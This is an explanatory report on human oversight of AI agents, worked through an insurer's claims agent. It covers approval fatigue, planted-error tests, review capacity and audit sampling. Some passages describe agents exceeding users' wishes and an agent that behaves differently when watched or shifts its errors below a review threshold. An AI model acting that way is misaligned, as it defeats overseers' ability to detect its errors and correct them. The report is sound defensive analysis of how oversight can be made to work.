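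A reviewer who has seen that the agent paid $1,900 for a kitchen floor is in much the same position. The reviewer starts from that figure and has a reason to look for evidence that supports it. Psychologists call this anchoring, and it can mislead a reviewer even if the agent offers no explanation.

### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer needs to know how to make a good valuation to recognise a bad one. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more work a machine takes over, the less practice people get at the work they must do when it fails. She called this an irony of automation. Mitchell and colleagues apply her argument to AI agents and conclude that overseeing agents wears down the skills oversight requires. They also warn that people who learn a job with an AI agent may never acquire those skills.

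The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors used the system for some examinations but not others. In the three months before the centres introduced it, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI.

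Lost skill may not explain the whole fall. The study was observational, and the patients examined without AI afterwards may have differed from the earlier ones. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have become less watchful because they were used to a machine pointing out each growth.

A study of pilots shows more clearly which skills fade. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. Reviewers depend on the second group of skills. A claims handler who has spent three years only approving payments may still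 read an invoice quickly but fail to notice that the fault the plumber describes could not have caused the damage.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise an action in the middle of a long plan. They are replying to people who expect users to adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Agents also change quickly, so a reviewer who has learned the faults of one version may soon face another. Much of the evidence about lasting damage from AI is still preliminary, however. The insurer could learn more about its own staff by having them settle some claims without the agent each year and comparing the results.

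### Dangerous commands in Claude Code

Programming agents are convenient for studying approval because they can ask a user for permission dozens of times a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 testers whom the company hired through a research firm for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the test was about.

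Only 143 testers refused the command, a detection rate of 13.6%. About 17% of those who saw it early in a session refused, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered at least 50 prompts. Each tester saw only one planted command, so these rates compare different people, and Anthropic does not say whether it set the timing at random. If testers who clicked quickly were also more likely to reach 50 prompts, part of the drop would reflect their habits rather than a loss of attention over the session.

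Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish these figures. It used them to support making "auto mode" the default in Claude Code, its programming agent, for many subscribers from 14 August. In auto mode, an AI classifier decides whether an action may go ahead, so customers can leave the agent working for longer. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that the testers approved. The testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943.

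The comparison leaves out false alarms, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused in this experiment. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test in which the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. Anthropic conceded in the same article that the classifier was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

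The testers may have been less careful than developers would be, since they had no project of their own to protect. On the other hand, they knew that someone was evaluating them, and an agent's real mistakes may be much less obvious than the planted commands. The experiment is good evidence that people can approve even blatantly dangerous commands, but the insurer should not assume a 13.6% detection rate for its own staff.

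Claude Code's ordinary users approve 97% of permission prompts. This rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully they review, because most of the commands are probably safe. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, which is more informative, although the two rates do not measure the same thing because people can reject a plan simply because they prefer another one. Still, users seem to engage more when asked about something they understand and care about than when asked about one command among hundreds.

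Many users also turn off some or all permission prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have either used a mode that skips permissions or turned off prompts for one common type of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks off. An auditor who finds an approval step in an agent's design therefore has to check whether it was on.

### Code reviewers who approved more and wrote less

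Anthropic measured each tester once, but *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people for up to seven months as they reviewed changes that AI agents had proposed to public software projects. Each person completed at least ten reviews, for a total of 11,429. The researchers split each reviewer's history at the midpoint in time and compared the two halves.

Reviewers approved 30.1% of proposed changes in the earlier half and 36.8% in the later half. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the average number of comments per review fell 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79, and the number of words in those comments fell 28%. Reviewers whose approval rates rose the most also tended to cut their comments the most. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, in which people look less closely at something after seeing it many times without a problem.

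Another explanation is that the agents' code improved, giving reviewers good reason to trust it more. Developers updated the agents during 2025, but Yu and colleagues did not directly measure whether the code got better. If it did, reviewers would approve more changes and find less to criticize. The drop in comments therefore does not show that reviewers were inspecting less, because a careful reviewer who finds no faults may not comment.

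Yu and colleagues tried several ways to separate these explanations. The typical size of the changes stayed about the same, so reviewers were not receiving smaller ones. In a statistical model, approval rose with the number of reviews a person had done and hardly at all with the date. This favours habituation, because better agents should also raise approval among people who start reviewing late. But a reviewer's experience grows over time, so the two effects are hard to separate.

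Reviewers in the same projects approved 37.8% of human-written changes in January 2025 and 29.1% in June, while approvals of agents' changes rose, so reviewers probably weren't becoming more lenient about everything. This comparison doesn't distinguish misplaced trust in agents from justified trust, since either would affect only the agents' code.

The median time between a proposal and its review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Reviewers might have spent that time reading, but Yu and colleagues think a growing backlog is more likely, and the data do not record when anyone had the code open. An insurer that saw approvals rise after several months would face the same uncertainty. To resolve it, the insurer could have a second person carefully reassess a random sample of approved payments from the early and late periods. If the later sample contained no more errors than the early one, the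 extra trust would be justified.

### Shortcuts in developers' own words

Interviews can reveal what reviewers do between opening a piece of work and approving it. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly used programming agents. Twelve worked at Microsoft, which also employed the researchers. The developers seldom watched an agent while it worked and concentrated on checking what it produced, for which they used four shortcuts:

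- They read the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed the plan.
- They treated code as correct if it passed its tests.
- They skimmed the results, the agent's reasons or a summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they did not know well.

One developer released a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had read every line and thought the code "looked legit". Another developer gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, although agents built on similar models can make the same mistake.

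Dhanorkar and colleagues call these shortcuts necessary adaptations rather than laziness. An agent can write far more code than a person can read, and it may change other parts of the code when asked to fix one fault, so the developer has to review everything again. The researchers at first disagreed about whether the shortcuts were risky or a way of coping, but a shortcut can be both. A passing test is good evidence if a person wrote it carefully and the agent could not change it, but weak evidence if the agent wrote it to suit its own code.

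Seventeen interviews cannot show how common the shortcuts are or how many faults they let through, but they suggest which ones an insurer should look for among its own staff. A claims reviewer who reads only the agent's summary, or approves a payment because it passed the automatic checks, is using the same shortcuts. The developers reviewed code more strictly when it was part of a larger system that other people relied on. One said he approved every line in such work, partly because colleagues would ask him how it worked.

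### What Article 14 requires of overseers

The EU AI Act relies on human oversight to limit the risks of the systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The provider must build in the necessary measures or identify measures for the deployer to carry out, and they have to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The overseers must be able, as appropriate, to:

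- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure

Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties start on the same postponed dates as the logging rules. The Act sets no minimum detection rate and no limit on how many cases one person may oversee, so regulators and courts will have to decide what "effectively" means.

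Knowing about automation bias helps reviewers modestly. Linda Skitka and colleagues (2000) had people monitor a simulated flight with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Training about automation bias made them less likely to follow a wrong instruction from the aid, but no better at noticing problems it had failed to report. An insurer's reviewer with this training might question a strange payment but still overlook the labour cost that the agent left out.

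The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, where at least two people must separately confirm a match. If two people each independently caught 60% of false matches, together they would catch 84%. But the benefit shrinks if both tend to be fooled by the same lookalikes, or if the second person knows that the first has confirmed the match.

Skitka and colleagues found that two people working together were as likely as one person to miss an automated aid's failures or follow its wrong instructions. The requirement for separate verification therefore matters. To benefit from a second opinion, the police or a company would have to hide the first person's answer from the second until both had decided.

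### Does required oversight excuse bad systems?

Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, thinks that rules requiring human oversight of algorithms can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that forbid fully automated decisions, require officials to keep their discretion, or require meaningful human involvement. He argued from experimental evidence that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect. They defer to wrong advice, override good advice, and often can't judge how accurate an algorithm is in a particular case.

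Green's larger objection is that the policies still make a doubtful system look safe enough to adopt. An agency can answer criticism of an algorithm by saying that an official makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on that official rather than on the people who bought or built the system. Green instead wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that their proposed oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve the plan.

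The AI Act requires effective oversight, not just a person's presence, so a company with an overwhelmed reviewer would arguably be breaking the law. But the requirement will work only if regulators ask for evidence that oversight is effective. If they accept a job description and a training certificate, it will give the false reassurance that Green describes.

Mitchell and colleagues share Green's doubts about present arrangements but think developers and employers can improve them with better interfaces, shorter sessions and jobs that reward careful review. Johann Laux (2023), a legal scholar who has studied the Act's oversight rules, proposes designing institutions on the assumption that overseers will sometimes fail. For example, overseers would have to give reasons for their decisions, which others could check. Both proposals are compatible with Green's demand for evidence, because someone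 still has to show that the improved arrangement catches errors.

Human review is also needed for appeals. The customer with the ruined kitchen floor needs someone who can listen to her and reverse the decision. The reviewer then has a specific complaint to investigate, and errors are much more common among disputed payments than among all payments, so the experiments on rare targets are less discouraging for appeals. However, appeals cannot replace checks beforehand, because many underpaid customers will never complain.

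Green wrote about governments, but his argument also applies to the insurer if it cites human approval as a reason to trust its agent. The insurer should then have to show what share of wrong payments the approvers stop. If they stop 14%, it needs other safeguards strong enough to protect customers without human approval.

### Asking for approval less often

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of AI agents that damaged, deleted or leaked users' files, or had weaknesses that could let them do so. User review was a factor in 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what a command would do. For example, a prompt to run a routine-looking setup program does not show what the program contains. Some cases involved both problems.

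Public reports cannot show how often such failures happen, but they suggest what to change. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the user's real files until the user accepts them. The user can review all the changes together at the end and see their actual effects. The system interrupts the user only for sensitive access, such as reading a secret key, because nobody can undo a leak.

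On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. Another 11 tasks had hidden harmful side effects, and agents noticed and undid the damage in eight of them. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes in the final review, so the outcome depended on whether the user noticed the harm.

An insurer could similarly hold most payments until the evening and then show a reviewer those far below the invoice, but ask the reviewer right away when the agent is about to change a customer's bank details. Filtering also makes errors more common among the cases people see. If 10 of 10,000 payments were wrong and software removed 9,000 correct ones from the queue, the share of errors would rise from 0.1% to 1%. But the software may also remove some of the wrong ones. The number of cases to send depends on the reviewers' capacity, but the insurer should always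 have someone check a random sample of those it leaves out.

### Breaks and rotation

Mackworth's results support short review sessions with real interruptions. Mitchell and colleagues recommend compulsory breaks, shifts for long tasks, and rotation between work with and without AI, which would also help people keep their skills. Yu and colleagues suggest limiting the share of the agents' code that any one person reviews, and having someone else inspect long runs of approvals.

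Neither group has tested whether rotation improves the review of AI agents. A reviewer who moves on every month may never learn the agent's typical mistakes, so rotation within a day seems a better starting point for the insurer. A handler could review the agent's payments for half an hour, settle some claims without the agent, and return to the queue later. The handler would get a break from approving payments and regular practice in valuing damage, while still becoming familiar with the agent.

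Breaks help little if the insurer rewards speed, because a reviewer with a quota of 60 payments an hour has a reason to approve doubtful ones. Mitchell and colleagues want employers to drop targets that discourage scrutiny and to bar people from giving approvals they would benefit from.

### Deciding before seeing the agent's answer

A direct remedy for anchoring is to hide the agent's answer until the reviewer has recorded their own. The reviewer of the kitchen-floor claim would read the policy and the invoice, enter $3,400, and only then see that the agent had paid $1,900. The difference would be hard to miss. The record would also contain evidence that the reviewer had judged the claim independently, which a click on "accept" cannot provide.

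Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested several ways of making people think before they accepted an AI's suggestion, including asking for their own decision first. In their experiment with 199 people, these methods reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations alone did. But participants rated the most effective designs lowest, and people who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more. If reviewers can choose their own settings, those who most need the safeguard might turn it off.

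The method is also slow, since the reviewer does nearly as much work as if there were no agent, so the insurer could reserve it for large payments and a random sample of small ones. The method works only if the reviewer still knows how to settle a claim. If handlers' independent answers get worse from year to year, the insurer will at least discover that they are losing the skill.

### Planting errors to measure the detection rate

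These remedies are worth keeping only if reviewers catch more errors than before. To find out, the insurer has to know how many errors reviewers missed as well as how many they caught. One way to measure this is to put known errors in the queue, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands. Airports have long done something similar with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and then notifies the screener that it was a test.

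Suppose the insurer plants 100 wrong payments over a month and reviewers catch 60. Their estimated detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 50% to 69%. If the insurer planted 20 errors and reviewers caught 12, the interval would run from about 39% to 78%, too wide to show whether most changes to the process had helped. The insurer would also have to count false alarms, because reviewers could otherwise raise their detection rate by flagging every payment.

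The detection rate also gives an estimate of how many real errors reviewers missed. If they caught 30 real errors in the same month, and caught real errors at the same rate as planted ones, the claims they reviewed contained about 50 real errors, and they missed about 20. Given the uncertainty in the detection rate, they could have missed anywhere from 13 to 30.

This estimate will be too high if the planted errors are easier to notice than the real ones. Reviewers who catch a $19,000 payment for a $1,900 invoice may still overlook missing labour costs. The insurer should plant copies of errors found through complaints and earlier audits, include several kinds, and report the detection rate for each. Even then, it would not learn how well reviewers catch kinds of error that nobody has discovered yet.

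Planted errors can improve attention as well as measure it. If a reviewer reads 200 claims a day and two are wrong, the error rate is 1%. Adding eight claims with planted errors raises the rate to almost 5% and adds only 4% to the reading. Vigilance research supports this practice, because people detect signals better when they are frequent. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several studies in which training with frequent signals improved people's later performance even when signals became rare. Telling reviewers immediately which planted errors they missed would also give them the feedback that helped Mackworth's watchers. The insurer would have to keep planting errors, because the measured detection rate applies to a queue that contains them and may fall if they are removed.

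The payment system must stop every planted payment, even if the reviewer approves it, or the insurer could send money to the wrong person. The log must also identify the payment as a test, in a field that reviewers cannot see, or it could confuse a later auditor. Reviewers may still learn to recognise the tests, for instance because the invented customers have no earlier claims.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses a planted error should get a break, a different task or more training. They also warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers may use the results to judge staff. Reviewers who expect punishment have a reason to share lists of the test cases or flag far too many payments. The insurer could instead publish only team-level results and use them first to look for faults in the screen, workload and session length, as airlines do when many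 crews make the same mistake on one landing approach.

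## Working out review capacity and choosing what to read

The insurer can use planted errors to measure what share of wrong payments its reviewers catch in the claims they read, but errors in unread claims still go uncaught. If a proper check takes six minutes, reading all 10,000 daily claims takes 1,000 hours. A reviewer who also attends meetings and answers questions might have six hours a day for checking claims, so the insurer would need about 167 reviewers on duty. Because the agent also works at weekends and each reviewer works five days in seven, the insurer would have to employ about 234, before allowing for holidays and illness.

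Few insurers would hire 234 people to check an agent. Suppose this insurer has 12 reviewers on duty each day. Together they have 72 hours, enough to read 720 claims, or about 7% of the total.

### Why a backlog keeps growing

If the insurer sent these reviewers 800 claims a day, they would finish 720 and leave 80 for the next day. After 100 days the backlog would be 8,000 claims, and a new claim would wait about 11 days. A team can catch up after one busy week, but if claims always arrive faster than the team reads them, the backlog keeps growing.

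Waits become long even before the team reaches its capacity. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model the review of AI output as a queue in which tasks arrive at random times. For a single reviewer, their formula for the average wait is:

wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × m

Here ρ is the share of the reviewer's time in use, m is the average time per review, and c is the standard deviation of review times divided by their average. If reviews average six minutes and c is 1, the waits are:

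| Share of time in use | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6 minutes |
| 80% | 24 minutes |
| 95% | 1 hour 54 minutes |
| 99% | 9 hours 54 minutes |

At 100% the wait grows without limit, even though the reviewer works as fast as claims arrive on average. This happens because claims arrive unevenly, and a reviewer can't use a quiet half-hour to check claims that haven't come in yet. Occasional long cases lengthen the wait further. If c were 2 instead of 1, every wait in the table would be two and a half times as long.

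Reviewing faster can also create work, because some missed errors lead to complaints. Bartolucci and Vivo assume that reviewers find fewer errors with each extra minute and that some errors survive any amount of review. Suppose that 10% of the agent's payments are wrong, that review can never reduce this below 2%, and that every three minutes of review halves the gap between the error rate and 2%. Suppose also that each remaining error later takes three hours to correct.

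| Review time per claim | Payments still wrong | Later work per claim | Total per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 18 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 3 minutes | 6% | 10.8 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| 6 minutes | 4% | 7.2 minutes | 13.2 minutes |
| 9 minutes | 3% | 5.4 minutes | 14.4 minutes |

With these invented figures, skipping the six-minute review would increase the insurer's total work. But if only a third of the affected customers complained, the later work would fall by two-thirds, and the insurer would spend the least time by reviewing nothing. The insurer's workload is therefore a poor guide to how much review its customers need.

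Bartolucci and Vivo also derive that reviewers trying to keep total delay down would pass more low-risk and medium-risk work unread as the queue grows, and would spend less time on the rest. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) similarly argues that review becomes nominal once the volume of material persistently exceeds capacity, and that rules such as Article 14 of the EU AI Act presuppose that this does not happen.

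### A company that doubled its programmers' output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured how code review changed at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before it is added to the program. The study covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

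The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. More developers were active too, so the total volume grew to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, which left about twice as many pull requests per reviewer.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one review by a person | 89% | 68% |
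| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A person's review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| A person's approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

If these shares cover the same periods as the growth in volume, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer wrote about three reviews with comments each month throughout, while approving roughly twice as many pull requests without comment. We would expect this pattern if each person had time for only a few thorough reviews a month, although a reviewer can also read carefully and approve without comment.

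Late in the study, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, so tired or hurried reviewers do not explain the whole decline. People were about as likely to review a developer's AI-written pull requests as that developer's other pull requests from the same month. The extra volume therefore seems to have reduced human review of all code, including code that people wrote themselves.

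He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. Both measures miss faults that nobody has noticed, and people were looking at less of the code. The company paid for unlimited AI use and had many new projects, so the researchers think other firms would probably see a smaller rise in output.

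Public software projects also have gaps in review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular projects, though people may have read some of them without commenting. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects at 224 organisations and found that people other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI. For developers who ran fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30%. Their rate had been only about 50% in early 2024, before the researchers could detect any AI-written pull requests, so the fleets cannot explain the whole gap.

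### How many random claims to read

The insurer can learn about all 10,000 claims by reading a random sample. Suppose that a share p of payments is wrong. A randomly chosen payment has a 1 − p chance of being correct, and n of them have a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of all being correct. To have a 95% chance of including at least one error, the insurer has to bring that second figure down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

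n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

If 1% of payments are wrong, n is 298.1, so the insurer has to read 299 claims. If 0.1% are wrong, it has to read 2,995. Dividing 3 by the error rate gives almost the same answers.

The total number of claims makes little difference unless the sample is a large share of them. A sample of 299 would work about as well for a million claims as for 10,000. But if exactly 10 of one day's 10,000 payments were wrong, a sample of about 2,600 would be enough, rather than 2,995.

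The formula assumes that reviewers notice every error they read. If they notice only a fraction d of errors, p in the formula becomes p × d, the chance that a random claim contains an error and the reviewer notices it. The last column below uses the 13.6% detection rate of Anthropic's testers.

| Payments that are wrong | All errors noticed | Half noticed | 13.6% noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 claims (30 hours) | 598 claims (60 hours) | 2,202 claims (220 hours) |
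| 0.1% | 2,995 claims (300 hours) | 5,990 claims (599 hours) | 22,026 claims (2,203 hours) |

Raising the detection rate from 13.6% to 50% would therefore cut the insurer's reading by almost three-quarters. A better screen or shorter sessions may cost less than the extra reviewers.

The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on sampling in company audits, recognises that auditors may miss errors in the documents they examine, but holds that good planning and supervision can make this and similar risks negligible. An amended version of the paragraph on these risks takes effect on 15 December 2026. Reviewers missed many errors in the experiments described above, so an insurer should measure this risk before treating it as negligible.

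If reviewers find no errors in a sample of 299 claims, the insurer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of claims contain errors the reviewers would notice. If reviewers notice only half of all errors, the true share of claims with errors could be almost 2%.

If reviewers do find errors, the insurer can estimate how many the day's payments contain. Suppose they find six in 600 claims and notice half of all errors. The sample then probably contained about 12 errors, or 2%, which suggests 200 wrong payments among the day's 10,000. Because reviewers found only six errors, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 70 to 430.

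As in the reconstruction drills, the insurer should draw the sample from the mail server's list of claims. It should not replace a claim whose record is missing with a more convenient one. Under *AS 2315*, an auditor who cannot examine an item has to consider whether treating it as wrong would change the conclusion. If it would, the auditor looks for other evidence.

### Weighting the sample by money

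A simple random sample gives a $60 claim for a broken window the same chance of selection as a $60,000 claim for a house fire. Financial auditors often want to find the errors that involve the most money, so they use monetary-unit sampling, which in effect selects dollars instead of claims. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/67* (2023) sets out one version for audits of EU regional and social funds.

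Suppose one day's claims total $15 million and the insurer wants about 300 selections. It divides $15 million by 300 to get an interval of $50,000. It lists the claims in order and numbers every dollar from 1 to 15 million. A computer picks a random starting point between 1 and 50,000, such as 17,350. Reviewers read the claims that contain dollars 17,350, 67,350, 117,350 and so on.

A $3,400 claim has a 6.8% chance of selection, because $3,400 is 6.8% of the $50,000 interval. A $34,000 claim has a 68% chance. The $60,000 claim is larger than the interval, so at least one selected dollar must fall inside it and reviewers will read it.

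The method also estimates the total error in dollars. The agent underpaid the kitchen-floor claim by $1,500 out of $3,400, or 44%. If the sample included this claim, it would represent a whole $50,000 interval, so the insurer would add 44% of $50,000, or about $22,000, to the estimated underpayment. For a claim larger than the interval, the insurer would add only the actual error.

An insurer that weighted the sample by the amount paid would mostly look for overpayments. The kitchen-floor claim's chance of selection would fall to 3.8%, because the agent paid only $1,900. A claim the agent wrongly refused would have no chance of selection, because the agent paid nothing on it. Under the Commission's regulation, items with zero or negative values go in a separate group, and no error rate is calculated for them. Weighting by the amount the customer asked for gives refused claims a chance of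 selection.

Even then, money is an imperfect measure of harm. A missing $300 may matter more to a poor customer than $3,000 to a rich one, so the insurer still needs a sample in which every claim has the same chance of being chosen.

The regulation also lets auditors do less work where an organisation's own controls are reliable. They must use a confidence level of at least 60% for highly reliable systems and at least 90% for unreliable ones. If 1% of claims contain errors, a random sample needs 92 claims for a 60% chance of including at least one error, and 230 for a 90% chance. An insurer using this approach should return to the larger sample whenever it changes the agent's model or system prompt, because its evidence of reliability comes from the old version.

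### Choosing the riskiest claims

The insurer can also use what it knows about earlier mistakes. Ordinary software could flag every claim in which the agent paid far less than the invoice, retried a blocked payment at a lower amount, or changed a customer's bank details just before paying. Picking out these claims by hand would use up the time it was supposed to save.

Risk-based selection can find many more errors per hour than random sampling. Suppose 100 of the day's payments are wrong, and the rules flag 500 claims that include 60 of them. Reviewers who notice 60% of errors would spend 50 hours on these claims and catch 36 wrong payments. A random sample of 500 claims would contain five wrong payments on average, and the reviewers would catch three.

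The other 40 wrong payments are among the 9,500 claims that the rules did not flag, and a reviewer can't tell from the flagged claims how many are there. GAO/CIGIE's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), which the US Government Accountability Office publishes with a council of federal inspectors general, likewise treats a hand-picked selection as unrepresentative. An auditor may not project the results of such a selection to the items left out, and must document the risk of serious error in those items and why the work was still sufficient.

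Rules also find only the errors that somebody thought of, as with the software that scans airline flights. If reviewers read only flagged claims, the rules will seem to catch everything, because every error the insurer knows about, apart from those customers report, will be of a kind the rules cover. A random sample of unflagged claims can reveal errors the rules miss. If the sample includes a claim in which the agent read an invoice in euros as dollars, for example, the insurer can write a rule for foreign currencies and search old claims for the same mistake.

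### A model in which more review makes a system less safe

Reading more of the risky cases may not improve safety, because the reviewers may tire. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a programming agent whose actions pass through a guard, a program that gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold go ahead, and a person reviews the rest, so lowering the threshold sends more actions to the reviewer.

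Turan assumes that the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity of C reviews. After that, each further review lowers the detection rate by two percentage points, until it reaches 20%:

detection rate = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, reviews so far − C))

In Turan's simulation, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, 60% of them at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onward. Turan ran the simulation on 125 actions and recorded the share of dangerous actions that got past both the guard and the reviewer.

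| Capacity | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if the person reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, the system was safest when the person reviewed about two-thirds to three-quarters of the actions.

The actions and the guard's scores are real data, although Turan chose many hard cases and labelled all 125 himself. He also had a language model label them in three roles, as a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded reviewer. The three roles' labels had an agreement score of 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Anyone setting a threshold therefore has to allow for disagreement about what counts as risky, though a model playing three roles is only a substitute for three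 people.

The fatigue curve is an assumption, because nobody measured a reviewer's starting detection rate, the two-point decline or the 20% floor. Turan presents the result as a consequence of the model, not a finding about people. Turan's reviewer also starts with a 100% detection rate, far above the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands even early in a session.

The model assumes that a reviewer's detection rate never recovers. If a fresh reviewer took over after every 25 reviews, or if a break fully restored the first reviewer, the model's detection rate would stay at 100% and reviewing everything would be safest. The result may therefore support adding reviewers or breaks as much as doing fewer reviews.

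Reviewing less also helps only if the guard leaves out mostly safe actions. If the guard chose at random, reviewing more actions would always catch more dangerous ones on average, because even the exhausted reviewer catches a fifth of them, and any that go unreviewed get through. The insurer should therefore shorten its reviewers' queue only by removing claims that a random sample has shown to be mostly correct. It could plant errors to find out how many claims to put in a session.

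### Where sampling fails

Sampling suits errors that happen often and do limited harm each, but it gives little protection against a single catastrophic act. If the agent sent $2 million to a fraudster, a random sample of 300 from 10,000 claims would have a 3% chance of including that payment, and reviewers would probably read it after the money had gone. *AS 2315* tells auditors to examine individually any item they consider too risky to leave to a sample. An insurer should go further and prevent the act by limiting the agent's spending, requiring approvals and blocking access to systems the agent does not need.

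A sample can also miss clustered errors if the insurer chooses claims in batches. Suppose a faulty update makes the agent get 100 payments wrong within 15 minutes, when it handles about 104 claims. Reviewers might find it convenient to read every claim from three randomly chosen quarter-hours, or about 312 claims, but they would have only a 3% chance of picking the bad one, because a day has 96 quarter-hours. If they instead chose 312 claims at random from the whole day, they would have a 96% chance of including at least one of the errors.

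Small clusters of errors are harder to find. If the agent underpaid all 20 claims from one village, a random sample of 299 would miss all of them more than half the time. A reviewer who found one might also take it for an isolated mistake. The insurer can group claims by, for example, district, type of damage and agent version, and sample some from each group. When a reviewer finds an error, the insurer should look at other claims with the same district, document format or rule version.

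An agent that behaves differently when someone is watching can make the sample look better than the rest of its claims. The formula assumes that the agent makes errors at the same rate in claims reviewers read and claims they don't. This is reasonable if a computer chooses the sample after the agent has finished and the agent cannot predict the choice. The assumption fails if the agent can tell test claims from real ones, or knows which real ones people will check.

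This can happen without the agent planning to deceive anyone. In the kitchen-floor case, it faced a $2,000 limit and ordered a payment just below it. If reviewers always read payments above $2,000, training that rewards the agent for avoiding referrals could shift more errors to payments below that amount. Fraudsters who learn the limit can also keep their invoices below it. The insurer should keep its selection rules out of the agent's instructions and always give every claim some chance of review.

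### A review plan for the insurer

No single method covers all these weaknesses, so the insurer's 12 reviewers need to combine several. The plan below uses 60 of their 72 hours and leaves the rest free so that urgent approvals don't wait long. The case counts are invented, and another insurer would need to adjust them to its own errors.

| Work | Cases a day | Minutes each | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
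| Approve payments above $5,000 and changes of bank details before they take effect | 100 | 12 | 20 |
| Read claims that the risk rules flag, before payment where possible | 150 | 6 | 15 |
| Read a random sample of all other claims | 100 | 6 | 10 |
| Read a sample of the other claims weighted by the amount claimed | 50 | 6 | 5 |
| Settle claims from scratch without seeing the agent's answer | 15 | 20 | 5 |
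| Review planted errors | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Search for more claims with the same fault as an error already found | Varies | Varies | 4 |

People would read 415 real claims a day, about 4% of the total. The plan takes a larger share of the hours needed to read every claim, 6%, because approvals and claims settled from scratch take longer than an ordinary check.

After six days, the random sample would contain 600 claims, enough for a 95% chance of noticing at least one error if 1% of payments were wrong and reviewers noticed half of the errors. After 30 days it would contain 3,000, enough for the same chance if only 0.2% of payments were wrong. The insurer could also use a month's sample to estimate how many wrong payments its rules miss. If reviewers found six errors in those 3,000 claims and had noticed half of the errors there, about 0.4% of unflagged payments would be wrong, or nearly 1,200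 a month.

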